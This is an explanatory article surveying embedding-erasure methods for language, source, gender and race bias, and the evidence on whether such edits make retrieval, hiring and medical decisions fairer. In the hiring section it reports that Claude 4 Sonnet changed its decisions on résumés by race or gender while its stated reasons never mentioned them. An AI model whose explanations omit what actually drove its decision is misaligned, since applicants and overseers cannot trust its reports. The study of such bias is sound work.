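| Court cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | E5-small | Recall at rank 1 | 0.398 | 0.752 |
| Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | GIST-large | Recall at rank 1 | 0.305 | 0.414 |
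| Swiss decisions, German and Italian | E5-large | Recall at rank 1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss decisions, German and Italian | MiniLM | Recall at rank 1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Swiss decisions, French and Italian | Nomic-v2 | Recall at rank 1 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| News, English and other languages | E5-base | Recall at rank 1 | 0.466 | 0.601 |

Erasure improved the results for all ten models in these collections, except where a score was already perfect. The largest improvement, from 0.18 to 0.83, came from a multilingual model whose embeddings already matched German and Italian content but also separated the languages. MiniLM isn't multilingual, and removing a language direction can't add knowledge of German or Italian.

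The improvement was usually larger when a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings (correlation 0.79). In the German and French court summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

### Side effects and weaker results

An edit that helps with one collection might damage the embeddings for other uses. To check this, Fan and colleagues tested the edits fitted to bills and news, and those fitted to court summaries, on 16 unrelated search and sentence-similarity tasks. They used two models, MiniLM and an English version of E5-base. The maximum score was 1. No score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021.

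This is good evidence that the edit is safe to leave in place when searching other texts. It is weaker evidence against the distortion in the tax example, which would appear in the collection used to fit the edit. Scores rose on that collection, so the benefit outweighed any distortion on average.

They also tried deleting the direction of greatest variation, which requires no labels. On court summaries, this worked about as well as LEACE for the E5 models but had almost no effect on MiniLM. On an unrelated test about consumer contracts, it reduced MiniLM's score from 0.656 to 0.029. Such a large drop from removing one of 384 directions is surprising and may reflect a mistake in the experiment.

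Erasure did little in some other settings. In 28 tests of finding a sentence's translation, 15 scores changed by less than 0.01, although one rose from 0.283 to 0.500. Removing the source from the embeddings of English news articles did not help when the articles came from dozens of publishers, many with only a handful of articles. The average embedding of so few articles mostly reflects what they were about.

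Removing language may also be harder for short queries than for whole documents. Huang and colleagues applied LEACE to three search models and tested them on questions and answers in 11 languages. *Mean average precision*, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top, rose from 25.5 to 33.4 for mDPR and from 31.1 to 39.1 for mContriever, but fell from 62.9 to 61.2 for LaBSE. Their own method, LANCER, instead adds a penalty during training for any correlation between the embedding and the language. It raised the three scores to 39.3, 42.6 and 64.5, but requires retraining the model and embedding every document again.

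### Deleting language features

*LangSAE Editing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) edits stored embeddings with a sparse autoencoder that has 262,144 features, at most 4,096 of which are active at once. Its training data were E5-large embeddings of 95.7 million passages in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

The method selects which features to delete by how often they are active. A feature is "frequent" in a language if it is active in at least 99.9% of that language's texts. To edit a text's embedding, the method deletes every feature that is frequent only in the text's language and every feature that is frequent in two or more languages, then rebuilds the embedding from the remaining features. It does this for both queries and documents.

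The main test used Belebele, a set of 488 passages translated into each of the ten languages, with 900 questions per language. All ten versions of the correct passage counted as relevant. The edit reduced the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 results for a Chinese question from 17.0 to 5.3. The next table uses nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. One baseline removes the directions of greatest variation regardless of language, and the other rebuilds the embedding without deleting any features.

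| Queries | Unedited | Main directions removed | Rebuilt only | LangSAE Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.340 | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.695 |
| Arabic | 0.485 | 0.419 | 0.493 | 0.681 |
| English | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.764 |
| Russian | 0.274 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Average, ten languages | 0.536 | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.653 |

On XQuAD, a similar test in six languages, the average rose from 0.714 to 0.861. Rebuilding the embeddings alone did no harm in either test, which is unusual. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) rebuilt another search model's embeddings using about 32 to 128 active features, and a measure of how high the first relevant result ranked fell from 0.411 to between 0.328 and 0.371. Kim and colleagues' autoencoder keeps more detail because it is hardly sparse, using about 3,457 active features to describe an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

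The gains are large, but it is less clear whether the deleted features represent language. A feature active in 99.9% of French texts and 99.8% of Spanish ones counts as unique to French. Deleting only these "unique" features lowered the Belebele average to 0.518. The gains appeared only when Kim and colleagues also deleted features frequent in several languages, which may include some that are active in nearly every text. They suggest that these shared features reflect common scripts or ways of splitting words. Deleting the shared features might instead mainly remove a component common to all texts, but Kim and colleagues did not test deleting them alone.

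The method is also sensitive to its threshold. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the Belebele average to 0.482, below the unedited score, and at 99.5% the average was 0.087. With another embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, the method raised the average only from 0.540 to 0.543.

### Subtracting the difference between translations

A much simpler edit may work just as well. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) embed passages and their translations, and calculate the average difference between each language's embeddings and those in the query's language. They subtract some or all of this difference from the embedding of every document in that language. On a version of Belebele with 14 languages, this raised E5-large's score for Chinese queries from 0.321 to 0.825. The set-up differs from Kim and colleagues', so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gain is at least as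 impressive.

Using translations also avoids the distortion in the tax example. In that example, a tax bill and a tax article differ only in source, by (0, 2), so subtracting that difference leaves the topic coordinate unchanged. However, Jang and colleagues needed 533,000 translated passages, while LEACE needs only labels.

With English queries, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 0.633 to 0.737 for E5-large, but by only 0.002 to 0.015 for five other models. Some of these five models gained much more with other query languages. For example, gte-Qwen2 rose from 0.658 to 0.851 on Vietnamese queries in Belebele.

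*Centring*, which subtracts each language's average embedding from its queries and documents, lowered the average score of the model bge-m3 from 0.715 to 0.703, while SHIFT raised it to 0.717. Jang and colleagues suggest that removing language components can also remove meaning, but that probably doesn't explain centring's lower score. They calculated both edits from the same translated collection, so the centred vectors should be the SHIFT vectors minus the average English embedding. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding removes no information, but it changes the angles that cosine similarity depends on.

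### Why this is easier than removing gender

Language labels are easy to obtain and usually reliable, whereas researchers often have to guess gender or race from names or places. Jang and colleagues tested SHIFT on E5-large with labels from an automatic language detector. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 0.499 to 0.600, compared with 0.613 with the true labels. Most of the gain disappeared on the one benchmark where the detector was right only 50.2% of the time.

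Language is also often nearly independent of what the user wants. As Huang and colleagues point out, translating a query and a relevant document into Arabic should not change whether the document is relevant. Removing language or source involves the same trade-off as in the biographies only if documents in different languages or from different publishers cover different subjects.

Finally, cosine similarity has no weights to retrain, so a search engine that uses it can't learn to use whatever language information remains after the edit. In contrast, retraining the profession classifier restored much of the gap that LEACE had closed. LANCER improved search even though nonlinear classifiers could still identify the language from its embeddings, so not all of the language information has to be removed.

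Other parts of a search system can still favour some languages. Many systems use a second model, a *reranker*, to reorder the first results. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that multilingual rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the query. Some systems then pass the documents to a language model that writes an answer with citations. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a document's embedding similarity to the query did not reliably predict whether the model preferred to cite the document in the query's language. Editing the embeddings may therefore do little to change which documents such a model cites.

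### When language or source should stay

Kim and colleagues warn that their edit can return more texts that users cannot read or check without a translation. For example, a patient who reads only Vietnamese and searches for a medicine's side effects may get an English leaflet that matches the subject but is useless to them. Similarly, the political scientist may want to remove source when grouping documents by subject, but needs it for the query "How did senators tweet about this bill?"

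A search engine can handle both cases by storing language and source as separate labels and filtering by them when the user asks. SHIFT also lets the operator choose how much of the difference to subtract for each language. With E5-large and English queries, subtracting more for one language brought more of its relevant documents into the top 20. Beyond a certain point, that language's documents displaced relevant ones in other languages, and overall recall fell.

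## Whether edited embeddings lead to fairer decisions

In document search, the edited vectors determine the ranking directly. In hiring or medicine, a trained classifier or the later layers of a language model often process the embedding before a decision is made, and this processing can reverse an edit or keep it from affecting the decision. Researchers therefore distinguish *intrinsic* measures of bias, which describe an embedding or a model's associations, from *extrinsic* measures, such as the gap in true positive rates between groups, which describe a system's decisions.

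### Whether intrinsic measures predict decisions

The best-known intrinsic measure is the *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT). It scores each word $w$ by how much closer it is to one list of words $A$, such as male words, than to another list $B$, such as female words:

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

WEAT then compares the average scores of two more lists, such as career words and family words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. If career words average 0.10 and family words −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the result is 1.6.

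Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts extrinsic bias. They trained word embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and made many versions with more or less bias by either removing up to 5% of the training text or moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They then froze each version and trained a new system on it, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For each system they measured the gaps in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct).

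WEAT did not correlate consistently with either gap across all settings. For pronouns, it had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps when the embeddings came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, its correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved words and negative when they had removed text. For gender bias in Spanish, no setting gave a positive correlation.

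The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the bias. Before any changes, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues showed that WEAT is a poor guide to decisions, but they did not test the projections used in most erasure methods because they expected a projection to improve WEAT without affecting decisions.

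Part of the disagreement arises because intrinsic and extrinsic tests use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias on WinoBias, the pronoun test, but little or none with bias in hate speech detection. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had an F1 gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias.

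Other intrinsic measures also depend on the data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when both used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models trained on the Bias in Bios biographies and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in the profession classifier, while others correlated more weakly.

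### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Many developers *fine-tune* a language model; that is, they continue training all its weights on data for their own task. The network can then relearn whatever an edit removed. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They deleted the pronouns from the biographies, then fine-tuned the model to predict professions from them.

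SentDebias finds bias directions in word embeddings and subtracts $\gamma$ times the component along them. This corresponds to $a=1-\gamma$ in the earlier formula for scaling a component, so $\gamma=1$ deletes the component. Applying SentDebias before fine-tuning weakened the model's association between pronouns and professions but hardly changed the decisions. Fine-tuned classifiers still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones.

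Even $\gamma=50$, which reverses the component and makes it 49 times as large, left almost the same pattern of gaps across professions (correlation 0.96). Rescaling a component is reversible, so fine-tuning can compensate for it. Deleting the component is irreversible but also made little difference, presumably because the biographies contain enough other signs of gender for the network to relearn the same associations. A network trained from random weights, with no earlier associations, ended up with a similar pattern of gaps (correlation 0.93).

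Steed and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the fine-tuning data. In their regression, increasing the share of women in a profession by 10% raised the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates by 6.5%. Reducing intrinsic bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%. However, balancing the number of men and women in each profession before fine-tuning left the gaps in true positive rates nearly the same (correlation 0.94). The share of women is probably a proxy for differences in how the biographies describe men and women, which balancing does not remove.

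Edits that retrain more of the model may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) found that an extra round of training to reduce bias can still help after later fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that weight changes computed to reduce bias in a base model also worked in versions of the model trained to follow instructions. However, the 2025 paper measured stereotype scores, not decisions.

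### Tests on newer language models

Most users of a language model now adapt it by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias carries over when it is adapted this way. They gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models the WinoBias sentences and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected which of two occupations a model chose. They measured this with both the model's raw next-word probabilities and multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

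However, both measurements used the same sentences, and *Choose Your Lenses* found that two measurements can correlate when they use the same data but not when they use different data. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the bias stayed the same size. For Llama 3 8B, the average bias on sentences with only one correct answer fell from 27.7% to 5.6% when the prompt included worked examples.

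*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a much weaker link between models' associations and their decisions in eight language models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one test, given only a person's surname, each model divided 100 points among possible schools or universities. The models gave high-status institutions between 6 and 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. In the other, they scored identical profiles with different surnames for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

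In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on these scores was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to settle. The correlation between association and effect was 0.20 ($p=0.63$), but this is weak evidence because there were only eight models and almost no score differences to predict. The individual results are more convincing. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points.

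These two studies measured outputs, not embeddings. The profiles in the surname study also stated the relevant evidence explicitly, which may have limited the surname's effect.

### Hidden attributes and unequal errors

Erasure, even when complete, is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal error rates. The next table gives invented results for two classifiers that sort biographies into surgeons and others. Classifier A receives one coordinate that is positive for half of the men and half of the women, so the coordinate contains no information about gender. Classifier B receives one coordinate that encodes the person's gender and another with evidence about their profession, but uses only the second.

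| | A: men | A: women | B: men | B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 45 | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| Others | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Others labelled "surgeon" | 5 | 38 | 5 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 47.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Share labelled "surgeon" | 50% | 50% | 45% | 24% |

Classifier A labels everyone with a positive coordinate "surgeon". Independence guarantees that equal numbers of men and women have a positive coordinate, but not that these people are surgeons. In this example, a positive coordinate is good evidence that a man is a surgeon but poor evidence that a woman is.

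Complete erasure can even rule out equal error rates. Suppose a classifier has the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both groups, whose true shares of surgeons are $p_0$ and $p_1$. The shares it labels "surgeon" then differ by

$$(p_1-p_0)(t-f)$$

For classifier B this difference is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. After complete erasure it must be zero, because the decisions cannot depend on gender. So if the true shares differ, the classifier can satisfy equalized odds only when $t=f$, which makes its decisions unrelated to who is a surgeon. It can still have equal true positive rates without equal false positive rates.

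Results for BERT embeddings of the biographies fit this pattern. When *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reduced them to 50 dimensions, a neural probe could predict gender barely better than guessing, but a profession classifier trained on them still had an average true-positive-rate gap of 8.2 points, down from 15.6 before the edit. A much milder edit, to 350 dimensions, achieved most of this improvement, with a gap of 10.4 points. It kept far more information about professions, although gender was easier to predict than with 50 dimensions.

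### Ranking résumés with text embeddings

In résumé search, as in document search, the embeddings determine the ranking directly. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added a name to the top of each résumé. They used 120 first names distinctive of Black men, Black women, white men or white women, always with the surname Williams. They then ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to each job description and checked whether the most similar résumés had more names from one group than another.

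The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, they favoured another group's names over Black men's names in every test. These percentages count the tests in which a group had a significant advantage, but do not measure its size.

A name can affect the ranking because résumés differ little in their similarity to a job description. A résumé from the right occupation was on average only 0.044 more similar to a job description than one from another occupation. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

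The direction of the racial bias is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. To reflect the make-up of the US population, Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names. They report that matching name frequencies differently could change which race the models favoured in most tests.

Changing a name also changes its spelling and how a model splits the text into pieces. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) compared name swaps with other edits in ColBERTv2, a search model that stores a separate embedding for each piece of text. Swapping one name for another changed a document's score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for swaps involving an invented string of letters and 1.5% for swaps of numerals.

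A large response to a name is therefore not enough to show racial bias, although the invented strings are an imperfect control because they also remove a recognisable name. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses better controls in its audit of résumé search. It swaps names within the same group and makes trivial changes, such as replacing line breaks with spaces, to measure how unstable an embedding model is in general.

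### Language models as recruiters

Some companies give a résumé to a language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black- or white-associated. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviewing applicants with white-associated names 2.1 percentage points more often. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

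Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train their models after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but their evidence about the earlier period comes from one model. The reversal matters for the choice of edit because steering a model towards an under-represented group could increase a gap that already favours that group. Removing the attribute's influence doesn't require knowing which group the bias favours.

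A model can also favour different groups in different decisions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. On average the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. Asking the models to be fair or to explain their answers did not reliably reduce the bias.

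Comparing groups only with each other can miss a bias that affects all of them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names and found that some models scored named résumés from every racial group tested lower than unnamed ones, while other models scored them higher.

### Editing race and gender inside a language model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether editing a language model's embeddings makes its hiring decisions fairer. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns to indicate a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long explanation of fair hiring.

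These instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, with a racial gap in interview rates of at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

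The gaps were hard to predict. A description of the company Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models were asked to give reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt also demanded a very selective choice. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasons.

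Karvonen and Marks then edited four models with downloadable weights. For each attribute, the edit has four steps at every layer:

1. Run the model on artificial scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants. Calculate each group's average embedding, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$.
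3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along this direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\left(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u\right)$$

4. While the model reads a résumé, set the component of every embedding $v$ along $u$ to the midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

If one group averages 3 along $u$ and the other averages −1, the edit sets every embedding's component along $u$ to 1, the midpoint. This is the earlier edit that sets a component to a constant. The choice of constant matters here because, in preliminary tests, setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

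The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks also tested a less direct signal of race by replacing the names with membership of an alumni network from a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black universities, and the edit removed most of this gap even though its directions came from scenarios unrelated to universities. Karvonen and Marks compare their results with those of Nguyen and Tan (2025), who erased a race subspace from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to new prompts.

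The edit changed how the models used race and gender without fully erasing them. Its success did not depend on hiding these attributes from linear classifiers, since the edit as described doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose the group averages differ by (1, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Step 2 turns the difference into a direction proportional to (1, 0.5). Removing this direction leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) between the averages, so a linear classifier could still detect the attribute.

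The next table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the other columns show the share of all applicants the model recommended for interview.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Interview rate, simple prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
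| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Each attribute splits the applicants in half, so raising the less favoured half to the level of the other raises the average by only half the gap. Even with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, closing them would add about 12 points in total. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

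Every test included an anti-bias prompt, so the experiment shows that the prompt plus the edit works better than the prompt alone, but not how the edit would perform by itself. Karvonen and Marks measured who got an interview, but not whether the model chose good applicants.

Still, this is the most direct evidence that editing embeddings can make decisions fairer. The test also avoids the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy, because the two applicants in each pair have identical qualifications. The groups therefore have equal base rates, and a fair recruiter should accept both at the same rate. Real applicants differ in more than their names, so the conflict can return when a company uses the edited model.

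### Medical images

Patients do not come in matched pairs, and diseases are often more common in some groups than in others. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined classifiers for chest X-rays from six datasets, along with skin and eye images. They found that the classifiers used demographic information as a shortcut when diagnosing disease. Training methods that corrected for these shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on new images from the same source.

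Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the fairest classifiers at one hospital were often not the fairest elsewhere. Classifiers whose embeddings contained less demographic information tended to stay fairer in new settings. They changed how the networks were trained instead of editing finished embeddings, so their result supports removing demographic information but does not directly test the erasure methods.

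An edit can fail in the same way at a new hospital. Suppose the average embeddings of older and younger patients differ by (1, 0) at the first hospital, so projecting out the first coordinate makes the averages equal. If the second hospital uses different scanners for its older patients, the difference there might be (1, 0.5), and the same projection would leave a difference of 0.5. The second hospital would need its own data to detect this.

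Later work by Askari and Golnari and in *Shortcut or Overlap?* suggests that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much the model relies on that attribute or which groups the model harms. These findings are compatible with the *Nature Medicine* study, which compared how well the fairness of different classifiers carried over to new hospitals. But the later findings mean a hospital can't use a probe to decide which groups to check.

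Removing the attribute may also be medically wrong. Suppose a measurement of 12 is normal for men but a sign of disease in women. A classifier that cannot distinguish men from women has to treat 12 the same for both, so it either misses sick women or raises false alarms about healthy men. In practice, the thresholds for severe left ventricular hypertrophy depend on age and sex.

Medical opinion about whether an attribute is relevant can change. For years, laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that included race. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation that uses age and sex but not race. When an attribute is relevant, a hospital can keep it in the embedding and measure missed diagnoses and false alarms for each group.

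### Use in deployed products

Companies have published little about whether their products edit embeddings to reduce bias. Most résumé-screening tools are proprietary, and Wilson and Caliskan cite reviews which found that most vendors do not explicitly say whether their models comply with anti-discrimination law. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a later summary of their work, adds that few laws require audits of these tools.

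One exception is New York City, which has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Courts may also force companies to disclose more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of a tool's decisions can reveal a gap between groups, but not whether the company edited embeddings to try to close it.

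Who can apply an edit depends on access to the model. A company that ranks résumés by stored embeddings can run LEACE on them, even if another company made the embedding model. Karvonen and Marks's edit changes every layer as the model runs, so for closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the developer or someone it gives that access can apply the edit.
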